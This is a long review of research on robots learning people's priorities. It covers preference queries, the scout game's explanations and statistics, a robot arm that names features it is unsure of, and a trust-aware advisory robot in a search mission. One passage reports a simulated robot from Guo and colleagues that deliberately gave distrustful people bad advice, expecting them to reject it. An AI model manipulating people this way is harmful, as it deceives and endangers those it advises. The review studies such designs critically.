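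Habibian and colleagues then had ten people teach a real robot arm to sort cups onto shelves. Without telling them, the researchers prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. When the robot asked informative questions, participants were unsure whether it had learned any of the three preferences. When it asked the combined questions, they recognised that it knew the shelf and the position but not the cup. In a separate study with ten other people, participants saw no significant difference in how well the two robots had learned their preferences. So a robot may keep people informed without learning noticeably less, though a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups of ten.

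The scouts are near the revealing end of this scale, but not at it. In the dishes example, a purely revealing question may show two movements with the same average height, making either answer useless. A scout's proposal competes with all the plans that leave it out, so the answer normally gives some information about the weights. But a best plan shows the commander only what the scouts currently believe, not how sure they are.

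### When a good question looks like no progress

The newer studies mostly keep information as the criterion but change what they combine with it. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains geometrically why pure information-seeking frustrates users. The robot learns most from options that score equally under its current weights, because the person's ranking then breaks a tie. It therefore looks for options whose features lie at right angles to its estimate of the weights. As the estimate approaches the truth, these options also lie nearly at right angles to the true weights and score close to zero, so the person keeps seeing mediocre behaviour even as the robot learns.

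Their alternative samples many candidates close to the behaviour the person has ranked highly so far, sorts them into as many groups as there are options to show, and presents the centre of each group. The options improve over time but still differ enough for the person to tell them apart. In simulation, which method worked better depended on the number of weights to learn. The table shows the average agreement between estimated and true weights over 30 rounds of ranking, where 1 is perfect.

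| Number of weights | Pure information gain | Improving and distinct options |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

With four weights, as in the scout game, asking for information was more accurate than the other method. It took about 0.4 seconds per question instead of 4 milliseconds, but a commander would hardly notice the delay.

Fourteen people then used three methods to teach a robot arm to hand over objects and a small tabletop robot to express emotions. On a scale from 0 (least preferred) to 2 (most preferred), pure information gain averaged 0.63, the alternative 1.48, and a version of the alternative without the grouping 0.89. People also felt that the robot adapted to them more with the alternative than with information gain. Their true preferences were unknown, so the study shows which method they liked but not which robot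 learned more. It is still the best evidence that supports Yuan and colleagues' argument, since people liked the robot better when its suggestions visibly reflected what it had learned.

### Aiming the question

A robot can also ask for information and say what it is asking about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) continues the work on the coffee-carrying arm that asked for new demonstrations of neglected features. This time the robot shows two movements and asks which the person prefers. It represents its starting belief about each weight as a bell curve. Where the earlier demonstrations were reliable, it keeps what it learned from them. Where the person paid little attention to a feature, it discards the misleading estimate and flattens the curve. For features that seem irrelevant, it concentrates the curve near zero. Because nearly all the uncertainty now lies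 in the neglected features, the most informative question is automatically about one of them.

In simulation, this method beat ordinary information-seeking by an average of 13 percent after five questions and 11 percent after ten. In a study where 12 people answered ten questions per task, both the corrected belief and a sentence naming the feature in doubt led to better rewards, and each made the other more effective. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, which it would have to infer in ordinary use. They also told participants what the robot should aim for, much as the scout game assigns its commanders a set of weights.

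When the simulated robot's explanations told people to attend to one neglected feature, its performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers taught it about that feature but not how to weigh it against the others. One participant said they were unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again as the doubt is resolved, but leave this to future work.

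Other projects look for better questions to choose from. Both versions of *CRED* (2025 and 2026) generate options by taking different weights from the robot's belief and planning as if each set were true. They also alter the surroundings so that the plans differ. *CRED* (2026) chooses among the results by mutual information. The earlier version, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), found the true reward within 15 questions in tests with ten simulated users. Compared with the best alternative, it cut the error in the reward by 84 percent in a grid world and 97 percent on street maps, but the robot's behaviour became only five percentage points more accurate in the grid world and one point more accurate on the maps. Evidently, much of what a robot can still learn about the weights at that stage does not change what it does, so the scouts'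 neglect of such questions seems less harmful.

People must also be able to answer the questions reliably. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) chooses questions using a model in which people answer less reliably when the options are hard to tell apart. Under this model, the best pair of options is similar enough to be informative but different enough to get a reliable answer. The scouts don't account for this, so a person's choice between two routes that differ by a few tiles may be close to random.

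The scouts also have only one kind of question. In *REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025), a robot chooses what sort of help to request. It simulates many possible next movements. If they fall into two clear groups, the person can settle the matter with a single choice. If they spread out in all directions, it may be better for the person to take the controls for a while. In between, the person can correct just one or two dimensions of the movement. The robot estimates how much uncertainty would remain after each kind of help and penalizes the kinds that demand more effort. The method resolves uncertainty about the next movement, not about what the person values, so it would not replace the scouts' learning. But a scout could use the same comparison to recognize when a yes or no is too little and, for instance, ask which of two goals comes first.

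### What a single set of weights leaves out

The scouts could not adopt most of these methods without changing how they store what they have learned. Mutual information requires a belief spread over many possible weights, and the scouts keep only one set. As in the damaged building, average weights are enough for choosing a plan but not for deciding what to ask. The scouts might arrive at (0.06, 0.54, 0.25, 0.15) after a single refusal or after fifteen consistent answers. Because their learning rate is fixed, the next surprising answer would change the weights by the same amount in either case. A robot that kept a belief would change its weights less after the fifteen answers. The scouts' larger adjustments may be an advantage if the commander's priorities change during the mission, but the scouts cannot distinguish such a change from a mistaken answer.

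The features are also fixed, so the scouts consider only time, bombs, exploration and resources. A commander who wants to keep the three scouts close together cannot tell them so, and each refusal for that reason shifts weight between goals unrelated to the refusal. The robots in the preference studies have the same weakness in a milder form. For example, Merker and colleagues' robot arm can learn that a feature on its list is irrelevant, but it cannot learn that the list is missing one.

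The scouts' score is also linear, but several newer methods don't require linearity. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents a way to sample from a belief over neural networks, so that a robot can choose questions by mutual information even when the reward is not a weighted sum.

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) combines a curved reward function with an explicit measure of uncertainty. The method is meant for assistive devices, such as robotic exoskeletons, where nobody knows how a setting will affect a particular user until that user has tried it. The program therefore learns how each setting affects the user and, at the same time, which effects the user prefers. It rates a trial by how much the result should clarify other comparisons near the point where the user's preference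 would switch. With 30 simulated users, this required fewer trials than choosing them by mutual information alone. Park and Collins have not yet tested the method on people.

Their program also estimates how consistently each user chooses, whereas the scouts apply the same two Boltzmann constants to everyone. If a careful commander and a hasty one give the same answers, the scouts infer the same weights for both, although the careful one's answers deserve more trust. Yuan and colleagues suggest fitting the model to each person over several games with different maps and weights. A single game provides little evidence for fitting the model, because an unexpected refusal can mean either that the commander is inconsistent or that the scouts have the weights wrong.

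## The Scout Exploration Game: what 135 players showed

Yuan and colleagues had psychology students from two University of California campuses command the scouts in a web browser for course credit. They wanted to know whether explaining the scouts' proposals would help the scouts learn more and help the players understand them better.

### Three groups, one kind of scout

The program randomly gave each student one of the seven sets of weights and placed them in one of three groups. The scouts planned, proposed and learned the same way in every group, and only the text that came with each proposal differed.

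| Group | Text with each proposal |
|---|---|
| Proposals only | The scout proposes to follow the line drawn on the map |
| Brief explanations | The same, plus a benefit, such as a place in the top 1 percent of sampled routes for saving time |
| Full explanations | The brief explanation, plus what the plan gains and gives up, and how the scouts' weights are changing |

Everyone first learned the rules from texts and videos and then took a test, which they could repeat once. The 167 students who passed went on to play. A game lasted about 16 rounds of feedback.

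In every round, the players also rated how satisfied they were with the latest proposals and explanations. After every second set of proposals, they set four sliders to the weights they thought the scouts were using. After every fifth set, they rated their trust in the scouts and answered a question that checked whether they were paying attention. The scouts did not use any of these answers to learn the weights.

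The sliders may still have affected the games. Estimating the scouts' weights may have prompted players to think about what the scouts still had to learn, and a commander on a real mission would rarely stop to make such an estimate. All three groups used the sliders, so the sliders cannot explain differences between the groups, but scouts may learn less from users who are never asked for these estimates.

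### How the scouts chose their explanations

Explanations used information from the scouts' planner about what they had observed, where they were and what weights they were currently using. The scouts also chose their plans with these weights, so the explanations described the real reasons for the plans.

The program built its explanations from templates with blanks to fill in. Some templates, for example, compared the plan with an alternative, and some named a target. The program chose between them using a hidden Markov model, a standard way of tracking something that changes over time and can only be observed indirectly. Here, the model used the player's satisfaction ratings to track which kinds of explanation the player found useful. If a player gave low ratings to explanations that compared two routes, the program would move towards templates without comparisons.

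Some templates also had a short form for messages the player had seen before. Yuan and colleagues took this idea from research on infants and apes. A chimpanzee that raises its arm before a playful hit may later use the raised arm alone as an invitation to play.

Every player who received explanations got adaptive ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether adapting them helped. Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of an explanation's quality, because a player may like a short message that leaves out something important.

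### From tau to pairs of goals

To measure how well the scouts had learned, the researchers ranked the four goals by the scouts' weights, ranked them again by the true weights, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau looks at every pair of goals and checks whether both rankings put the same goal first:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If no weights are equal, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + tau) / 2. Four goals make six pairs, so a scout that guessed at random would get three of them right on average. The groups' results were:

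| Group | Tau | Pairs in the right order | Out of six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | 60% | 3.6 |
| Brief explanations | 0.4 | 70% | 4.2 |
| Full explanations | 0.5 | 75% | 4.5 |

Yuan and colleagues write that the scouts in all groups correctly ranked at least 60 percent of the goals' importance. That minimum is only 10 points above chance, since guessing would get 50 percent of the pairs right.

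Tau also doesn't measure how large the weights are. Suppose a commander has the true weights in the first row below, and a scout again proposes to hurry past a suspicious circuit and pick up some gold. This plan gains 0.4 on time and 0.2 on resources but loses 0.6 on bombs.

| | Time | Bombs | Exploration | Resources | Tau | Value of the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.03 | | −0.07 |
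| Estimate A | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1 | +0.28 |
| Estimate B | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.67 | −0.09 |

Estimate A has a perfect tau, but a scout using it would favor hurrying past the circuit, against the commander's wishes. Estimate B reverses one pair of goals but still leads to the right decision. A high tau therefore shows that the scouts rank the goals in roughly the right order, but they may still make bad trade-offs between them.

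### What the scouts learned

The scouts' ranking improved between the start and the end of the game in all three groups (p = 0.007 with proposals only, p < 0.001 in the other two), but much less consistently without explanations. If the changes in tau followed a bell curve, the test statistics imply no improvement in about a third of the games with proposals only, compared with about 7 percent with brief explanations and 4 percent with full ones.

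The groups already differed clearly a quarter of the way through the game, and they still did at the end (p < 0.001 at all four points tested). Group membership explained about 22 percent of the variation in tau at the quarter mark and about 15 percent at the end. Brief and full explanations did not differ significantly, but with 45 players in each group, a real gap of 0.1 could easily go undetected.

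According to Yuan and colleagues, the scouts' estimates had converged a quarter of the way through the game, after about four rounds and at most 12 yes-or-no answers, so their ranking hardly improved in the remaining 12 rounds. This may be because the scouts propose only their best plans, and once those plans are acceptable, the commander has little to correct.

The analysis excludes 32 of the 167 students. Nineteen failed the attention check, and the researchers removed another 13 as outliers because their alignment scores were unusually far from the rest at some point in the game. Removing the outliers is questionable because the experiment was designed to compare these scores. Without the extreme scores, the remaining games are more alike, so the differences between groups look more certain than they are. Of the 13 outliers, seven had received full explanations, two had received brief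 ones and four had seen only proposals.

To see how much the exclusions could matter, we can treat the reported values of tau as averages and assume the worst case. If the nine players removed from the explanation groups had all scored −1 and the four removed from the proposals-only group had all scored 1, the averages would be 0.27 with proposals only, 0.34 with brief explanations and 0.30 with full ones. Both explanation groups would still be ahead, though by too little to be convincing. The real scores were surely less extreme, so the exclusions probably exaggerate the benefit of explanations but do not account for all of it.

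### Equal weights

The percentages in the table assume that no two goals have equal weights, but two of the seven assigned sets had two equally important goals. Four had one dominant goal, and if the other three goals in such a set had equal weights, only three of the six pairs of goals had a correct order.

If a commander puts a weight of 0.7 on time and 0.1 on each of the other goals, a scout that puts time first has learned the whole ranking. Its score depends on which version of tau the researchers used. The simplest version, tau-a, divides by all six pairs, including the tied ones, while tau-b partly corrects for ties.

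| Version | Highest score for a scout with no ties | Correct pairs if tau is 0.2 | If tau is 0.4 | If tau is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 0.50 | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Tau-b | 0.71 | 64% | 78% | 85% |

The percentages here count only the three pairs that have a correct order. A program might also break ties arbitrarily, such as by the order in which it lists the goals. If that order were unrelated to the scouts' ranking, the scores would on average be the same as with tau-a.

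If most of the assigned sets were like this one, the scouts learned more than the usual reading of tau suggests. With tau-a, 0.5 would be the highest possible score on such sets, and the scouts' scores would have stopped rising because they had reached that maximum.

Yuan and colleagues do not state in the article which version they used. Gao (2022), in *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration*, and Yuan (2022), in *Communicative Learning*, also describe the experiment in their dissertations, but neither explains how he treated ties. The choice of version also matters at the start of the game, when the scouts' four weights are equal, so all six pairs are tied. Tau-a is then zero, while tau-b is undefined because its formula divides by zero. The comparison between the start and the end of the game must therefore rest on a convention that the researchers don't describe.

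The team published its data as *Dataset from: In-situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (2022), so recalculating the scores should settle the matter. The comparison between groups is less affected than the absolute scores, because players in all groups drew their weights at random from the same seven sets.

### What the players learned about the scouts

The researchers used the sliders to measure alignment in the other direction. They again used tau to compare the weights each player thought the scouts were using with the scouts' actual weights.

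Players' estimates improved during the game if they saw brief explanations (p = 0.002) or full ones (p = 0.007), but not if they saw only proposals (p = 0.78). Full explanations led to better estimates than proposals alone at the halfway point, at three-quarters and at the end (p < 0.001 each time), while brief explanations did so only at the end (p = 0.026).

The advantage of full over brief explanations is less certain. The differences at all three points favour full explanations, but none of the p-values (0.019, 0.030 and 0.031) would pass a strict correction for testing three times. Some of this advantage is also unsurprising, because full explanations included information about how the scouts' weights were changing, which is close to what the sliders measured.

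Estimates converged halfway through the game for players given full explanations and three-quarters of the way through for those given brief ones. In both groups, the scouts' ranking had settled before the players' estimates did, which probably made it easier to estimate.

Players who saw only the scouts' proposals did not learn what the scouts believed. Yuan and colleagues had the scouts propose their best plan, instead of the most informative one, partly to show the commander those beliefs. The result counts against that reason for the design. A plan depends on four weights, three scouts and a half-hidden map, and many different sets of weights could produce the same plan. More informative proposals might have been even more confusing, but no group saw any. Still, it seems that a robot has to state its priorities if its user is to know them.

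### Why a short sentence may be enough

Yuan and colleagues attribute the benefit of explanations to a loop in which players better understand what the scouts currently believe, give better feedback, and so help the scouts learn more. This behavior fits the scouts' pragmatic learning rule, which assumes that the commander chooses answers for their effect on the scouts' weights.

Some of the results do not fit this account well. Players with full explanations understood the scouts better than players with brief ones, but their scouts did not learn significantly more. The researchers suggest that players may have been too busy with the map and the three scouts to use the extra information. Or, with only eight possible answers in each round, players may have been able to find the best one without understanding the scouts in detail.

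The timing is also awkward, because the scouts with explanations were already ahead at the quarter mark, while the researchers report differences in the players' understanding only from the halfway point onwards. But players had answered the slider question only about twice by the quarter mark, so any difference that early would be hard to detect.

A simpler possibility is that the explanations helped players judge the plans. Without an explanation, a commander who cares about bombs has to work out from a line on the map whether the scout will investigate a circuit. A commander who reads that the route saves time can reject it because time has a low weight. The commander can do this with only a brief explanation and no idea of what the scouts believe.

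More consistent answers would speed up learning even if the learning rule stayed the same. In the Boltzmann model, a commander who cares only about bombs refuses the proposal to hurry past the circuit 65 percent of the time if the rationality coefficient is 1, and 95 percent of the time if it is 5. Over a hundred answers, refusals would outnumber acceptances by about 30 with a coefficient of 1 and 90 with a coefficient of 5. Acceptances push the weights the wrong way, so the scouts would at first make about three times as much progress per answer with the higher coefficient.

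If this account is right, the scouts depended on explanations that described the plans fairly. A brief explanation mentions only a benefit, so a commander who values saving time and dealing with bombs equally could accept a route in the top 1 percent for saving time without noticing that it does very badly on the bomb goal. This could have happened under the two sets of weights with equally important goals, but Yuan and colleagues do not report the results for each set separately.

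### Time and trust

Full explanations took much longer. The table divides the average length of a game by the average number of rounds.

| Group | Minutes per game | Rounds per game | Seconds per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 20.8 | 15.4 | 81 |
| Brief explanations | 22.5 | 16.4 | 82 |
| Full explanations | 32.3 | 16.2 | 120 |

Brief explanations therefore took almost no time and gave the scouts most or all of the benefit. Full explanations added more than half a minute to each round. That may be worthwhile if the commander needs to know the scouts' priorities, for example before letting them continue alone, but the extra time has little benefit if the commander only wants the scouts to learn quickly.

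Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, as measured by players' ratings of how confident they were in the scouts and how likely the scouts' actions were to cause harm. Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts were certain to reach their destination and unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake, so players in all groups had good reason to trust them.

### What one learning rule for everyone leaves untested

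All three groups had the same scouts, so any difference in learning had to come from the players' feedback. This was the right way to test explanations, but it left pragmatic inference untested. No group played with literal scouts, so it is unknown whether the pragmatic term in the learning rule helped, made no difference or did harm.

Yuan and colleagues nevertheless write that the results verify the effectiveness of their learning model. The results do show that the whole system can learn something about a person's priorities from a few yes-or-no answers. But a scout that took those answers literally might have done equally well, or even better if the players were mostly judging plans rather than teaching.

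A direct test would give some players literal scouts and others pragmatic ones, with and without explanations. An easier test would run a literal learner on the recorded answers, much as Milli and Dragan reused recorded routes. This would be only a partial check, because a literal scout would have had different weights after the first round and so would have made different proposals.

The assigned weights also made the players' task easier, because players could look up on the screen which goal mattered most. Real commanders may be unsure about their priorities or change them during a mission. Most of the assigned sets gave one goal clearly more weight than the others, and someone who values four goals almost equally would be harder to learn from.

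The researchers left the effect on task performance to future work. Scouts that rank the goals more accurately should serve their commander better, but perhaps not by much. In tests of the question-asking method *CRED*, much more accurate weights led to only slightly better behaviour. A useful next measurement would be how many more points the scouts earned in the groups with explanations, scored by the commander's own weights.

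### When a robot arm explains what it has not learned

The scouts explained their plans, while the coffee-carrying arm in *Robots That Know What to Ask* tells people which feature it has not understood. The researchers tested this on a real arm, and their results suggest a different reason why explanations help.

The robot first works out which features people neglected in their demonstrations by measuring how much each feature varies. If someone holds the cup upright in every demonstration but passes the laptop at 10, 30 and 50 centimetres, they probably paid attention to the cup and not to the laptop. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the researchers simulated people who attended to different combinations of features, and recorded how much each feature varied when people attended to it and when they did not. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to find the set of neglected features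 that best fits the variation it has seen.

A feature can also vary because the person doesn't care about it. To avoid pointless questions, the robot first asks a language model which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task.

When the robot requests new demonstrations, it names the neglected feature. It then treats the original demonstrations as reliable about every feature except that one, and the new demonstrations as reliable only about that one. In simulations with one neglected feature out of four, this method recovered the true reward better than asking about random features. It helped little when the neglected feature was the cup's height above the table, because movements that served the other three goals often kept the cup at a good height too.

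Twelve people, six women and six men, then taught the real arm by guiding it by hand. All of them knew the four aims, which were to keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from electronics and away from people. Each person taught the robot in three ways, in varying order. In one, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In another, it first performed the movement it rated best. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. After practising, people gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks, in which the neglected feature was the distance to a person or to the laptop. The researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature, so the study tested the explanation and not the robot's ability to identify the neglected feature.

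The researchers scored the robot's chosen movements from 0 to 1 by how well they met the true aims. New demonstrations given after the explanation raised this score by 0.021. Those given without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and those given after the robot had shown its movement lowered it by 0.016. The explanation was significantly better than both alternatives (p < 0.001), though the difference was only about 4 percent of the scale.

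This comparison mixes two effects, because the robot gave the demonstrations different weights for different features only after an explanation. When the researchers switched this weighting off, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also lowered the score, by 0.017. When they switched it on for all three ways of teaching, the differences between them were no longer significant. So most of the gain seems to have come from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations, although 12 people are too few to rule out a moderate improvement in the demonstrations themselves.

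| | Scouts | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, each in one group | 12, each taught in all three ways |
| Feedback | Yes or no to a plan | Guided movements |
| What the robot explained | Why it proposed the plan | Which feature it was unsure about |
| Same learning rule throughout | Yes | Not in the main comparison |
| Probable source of the benefit | Better feedback | Better interpretation of the feedback |

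A question can therefore help a robot even if people's answers hardly improve, because the robot knows what the answers are about. The scouts could not benefit in this way, since they used the same learning rule whether or not the player had read that a route was good for saving time. They attributed a refusal to all the differences between the plans.

In both studies, people found it hard to tell from a robot's behaviour what it had misunderstood. They often concentrated on the wrong feature after watching the arm move, but nearly all of them reported concentrating on the right one after the explanation. Their movements changed too, but mostly in the other features, which varied more from person to person because people paid less attention to them.

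The average distance from the laptop or the person hardly changed, and it varied more between people. The wording may be the reason. When the robot was uncertain about "distance to the laptop", some people showed it a safe working distance while others moved as far away as they could. People could tell from the sentence what the problem was, but they had to guess what kind of answer the robot needed. The researchers suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

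As in the scout game, better results did not make people like the system more. Five of the 12 participants preferred the explanation, five preferred to see the robot's movement and two preferred no guidance. The mental and physical effort they reported did not differ significantly either. People who preferred the movement often said it gave them something concrete to correct, while those who preferred the explanation liked knowing where to concentrate. A robot could show its planned movement and also name the feature it is unsure about, but the study did not include that combination.

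## Searching a town for threats: learning from advice taken or refused

In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) studied a robot that learns from people who act on their own preferences without being asked to teach it. The scouts' commanders, by contrast, judged proposals by weights that the program had assigned, and the scouts treated every answer as a message.

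Participants play a soldier who searches 40 buildings in a town where gunmen may be hiding. At each building, a drone reports how likely a threat is. A robot then advises the soldier either to enter directly or to send for an armoured vehicle first. The vehicle gives full protection but takes about 15 seconds to arrive. A soldier who enters without it loses five points of health if a gunman is inside. The participant can ignore the advice.

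*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), a later chapter on the same project, adds that 23 of the 40 buildings held a threat and that the time limit was 25 minutes. Someone who always sent for the vehicle would spend ten of those minutes waiting, while someone who never did would lose 115 points, more than the soldier has if health starts at 100.

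The value function has two goals:

value of a choice = −(weight on health × health lost) − (weight on time × time lost)

The weights sum to 1, so the robot only has to learn the weight on health. Participants knew that they should limit harm and finish quickly, but they decided for themselves how to balance the two. This makes the task more realistic than the scout game, but nobody knows the true weights. Before each mission, participants set a slider between saving health and saving time. Bhat and colleagues used these settings to score the missions, but they do not report comparing them with the weights the robot learned.

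### Agreement or trust

People may take advice because they agree with it or because they trust the adviser. The robot's model allows for both. It assumes that a person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust, *t*, and otherwise decides alone by the Boltzmann model. If *q* is the probability that the person would have chosen the advised option alone, then:

P(accept) = t + (1 − t) × q

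P(refuse) = (1 − t) × (1 − q)

Only *q* depends on the person's weights. The robot calculates *q* for every possible weight on health, updates its belief with Bayes' rule, and uses the mean of that belief as its estimate.

Suppose trust is 0.7 and the robot advises sending for the vehicle. Without advice, a person who prioritizes time would have sent for it with probability 0.2, and a person who prioritizes health with probability 0.8. The robot initially considers the two types of person equally likely.

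| The person | Probability if time-minded | Probability if health-minded | Robot's new belief that the person is health-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 0.76 | 0.94 | 55% |
| Refuses | 0.24 | 0.06 | 20% |

The acceptance is weak evidence of the person's priorities, because even someone who puts time first usually follows a robot they trust. Someone who puts time first is four times as likely to refuse as someone who doesn't, so the refusal outweighs six acceptances.

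Trust doesn't affect how much the robot learns from a refusal. The factor (1 − t) appears in both probabilities and cancels, so the ratio is 4 at any level of trust below 1. The ratio for an acceptance is also 4 at zero trust, but it falls to 1.95 at a trust of 0.3, 1.24 at 0.7 and 1.03 at 0.95. A more trusted robot therefore learns less from each acceptance and sees fewer refusals.

### How the robot estimates trust

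The robot keeps two running totals for each person, one for good experiences with its advice and one for bad ones. These are the parameters of a beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown probability. Average trust is the good total divided by the sum of the two. For example, if the totals are 7 and 3, trust is 0.70. If a success adds 1 to the good total, trust rises to 0.73, and if a failure adds 2 to the bad total, it falls to 0.58. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, also gave a failure twice the effect of a success when they simulated a similar mission, because people react more strongly to an automated system's failures than to its successes. Bhat and colleagues' robot fits the size of each effect to the individual.

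Advice counts as a success if following it was at least as good for the person as doing the opposite, given what was in the building. In an empty building, using the vehicle only wastes time, so advice to use it counts as a failure even if the drone had estimated a 90 percent chance of a threat. If a gunman is inside, the same advice is a success only for someone who would rather lose the 15 seconds than lose health.

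The robot's estimates of the weights and of the person's trust therefore depend on each other. If it mistakes someone who cares more about time for someone who cares more about health, it will record successes where the person saw failures, and overestimate their trust.

### When the robot misjudges trust

A wrong estimate of trust distorts only what the robot learns from acceptances, but that can still lead it to the wrong weights. Suppose a time-minded person has a trust of 0.7, but the robot thinks it is 0.2 and keeps recommending the vehicle. The robot treats each acceptance as 2.3-to-1 evidence that the person is health-minded. Because the person accepts about three times in four, the acceptances outweigh the refusals, and the robot becomes increasingly confident in the wrong weights. In this example, that happens whenever the robot estimates trust at below about 0.47. The mistake persists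 because the robot has no reason to change its advice.

Overestimating trust has the opposite effect. If the person is health-minded and the robot estimates trust at above about 0.86, it discounts nearly all the acceptances, so a few chance refusals can lead it to infer that the person is time-minded. It then starts recommending direct entry, which the person refuses more often. Those refusals move its belief back toward health-minded, so the belief may fluctuate but won't settle on the wrong answer.

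In the experiments, participants reported their trust on a slider after every building, which kept the robot's estimate close to their answers. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, had tested the trust model on 45 people who each searched 100 houses. The model's predictions were typically off by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. An error of that size would not reverse the learning in either example, but it would make the learning less than half as fast. The model was less accurate for some participants, whom the researchers called oscillators, because their trust changed quickly. Estimating trust would be harder on a real mission, where asking for a rating after every building would be impractical.

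The robot can also be wrong about what people do when they distrust it. The 2022 study assumed that they do the opposite of what it recommends. Under that assumption, a robot that knows a person's trust can learn nothing about the weights from their choices, because the probability of accepting is *t*. Guo and colleagues simulated a robot that made this assumption about people who in fact ignored the advice when they distrusted it and decided for themselves. The robot gave distrustful people bad advice on purpose, expecting them to reject it. The mission's total cost was higher than with a robot that had the right model, by 2 to 3 percent when trust started high and by 10 to 14 percent when it started low.

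### Three robots and two starting beliefs

Bhat and colleagues compared three robots. The first used fixed weights and assumed that everyone shared them. The second learned the person's weights and used them to predict the person's trust and choices, but still chose its advice using its own fixed weights. The third learned the person's weights and adopted them as its own. Each participant completed one mission with each robot, in varying order, without knowing which robot was which.

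In Experiment 1, with 30 students, the robot started with a belief that leaned towards health. The researchers had produced this belief by running the learning algorithm on the choices from the 2022 study and averaging the results into one distribution. In Experiment 2, with 24 students, the robot started with a uniform belief, in which every weight on health between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

| Average result | No learning | Learns, keeps its own weights | Learns and adopts |
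|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (belief from data)** | | | |
| Trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Advice accepted, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Performance (0 to 100) | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Experiment 2 (uniform belief)** | | | |
| Trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Advice accepted, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
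| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Performance (0 to 100) | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

In Experiment 1, learning brought no benefit. The only significant difference was that people were less willing to rely on the robot that adopted their weights than on the one that never learned (p = 0.012). Bhat and colleagues suggest that even small adjustments made the robot harder to predict. The result may also be due to chance, because they compared the robots on seven measures, and seven independent tests would have about a 30 percent chance of producing at least one false positive.

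In Experiment 2, people trusted the robot that adopted their weights much more and accepted its advice more often (p < 0.001 for both overall comparisons). They also reported less frustration with it. By the end of the mission, trust was still 0.64 with the adopting robot but had dropped to 0.33 with the robot that never learned. The robot that learned the weights without acting on them did hardly better than the one that learned nothing. So people responded to the advice itself, whereas trust had stayed about the same in the scout game, where only the explanations differed.

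Two related publications add little independent evidence. The 2024 chapter reports data from the same 24 people. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, found a similar pattern in 12 people, but the team was still collecting data at the time, so the 24 may include those 12.

### Which weights the other robots kept

The benefit of learning depends on how bad the fixed weights were. Bhat and colleagues do not report these weights in their paper on the two experiments, but related publications strongly suggest that they were 0.5 in Experiment 2. In the 12-person study, the researchers set the fixed weights to 0.5 because that is the average of the uniform starting belief. In the simulations of the 2024 chapter, they set the non-adapting robot's weight on health to 0.5 for the same reason.

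The evidence for Experiment 1 is indirect. Bhat and colleagues attribute the lack of a benefit to the robot's weights already being close to people's own. This makes sense only if the fixed weights also came from the data and leaned towards health. If so, the experiments differed both in the learning robots' initial estimates and in how good the fixed weights were.

A weight of 0.5 sounds neutral, but it can produce extreme advice. In the chapter's simulations, meeting a gunman without protection and waiting for the vehicle each cost 10 units. The vehicle is then worth using when

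chance of a threat > weight on time / weight on health

| Weight on health | The robot recommends the vehicle when the chance of a threat is above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% (never) |
| 0.6 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 11% |

With equal weights, the simulated robot never has a reason to recommend protection, no matter how dangerous the building looks. The researchers do not state whether the robots in Experiment 2 used the same costs. If so, the robots' advice was reckless rather than balanced.

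The slider used different units. The performance score adds the percentage of health left and the percentage of time left, each multiplied by the person's weight for it. Meeting a gunman reduces the soldier's health by 5 percent, while a wait uses 1 percent of the time. Someone who sets the slider in the middle should therefore use the vehicle whenever the chance of a threat is above 20 percent. A robot with a weight of 0.5 and the simulation's penalties would advise against using it at every one of those buildings.

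Experiment 2 therefore shows that learning is much better than a poor default, but not that it is better than a good one. People trusted the non-learning robot in Experiment 1 slightly more than the adopting robot in Experiment 2 (0.73 compared with 0.65), and they accepted its advice about equally often. The two experiments involved different people, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a designer who has records of earlier users may gain more from averaging them than from learning each new user's weights from scratch.

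An average works best when users are alike. All the participants were students at the same university, and Bhat and colleagues expect the starting belief to be less accurate for a more varied population. They also note that most people care more about the soldier's health than about time. If users were split between two opposite priorities, the average would suit nobody, and learning might help even a robot that started from good data.

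### More trust without a better score

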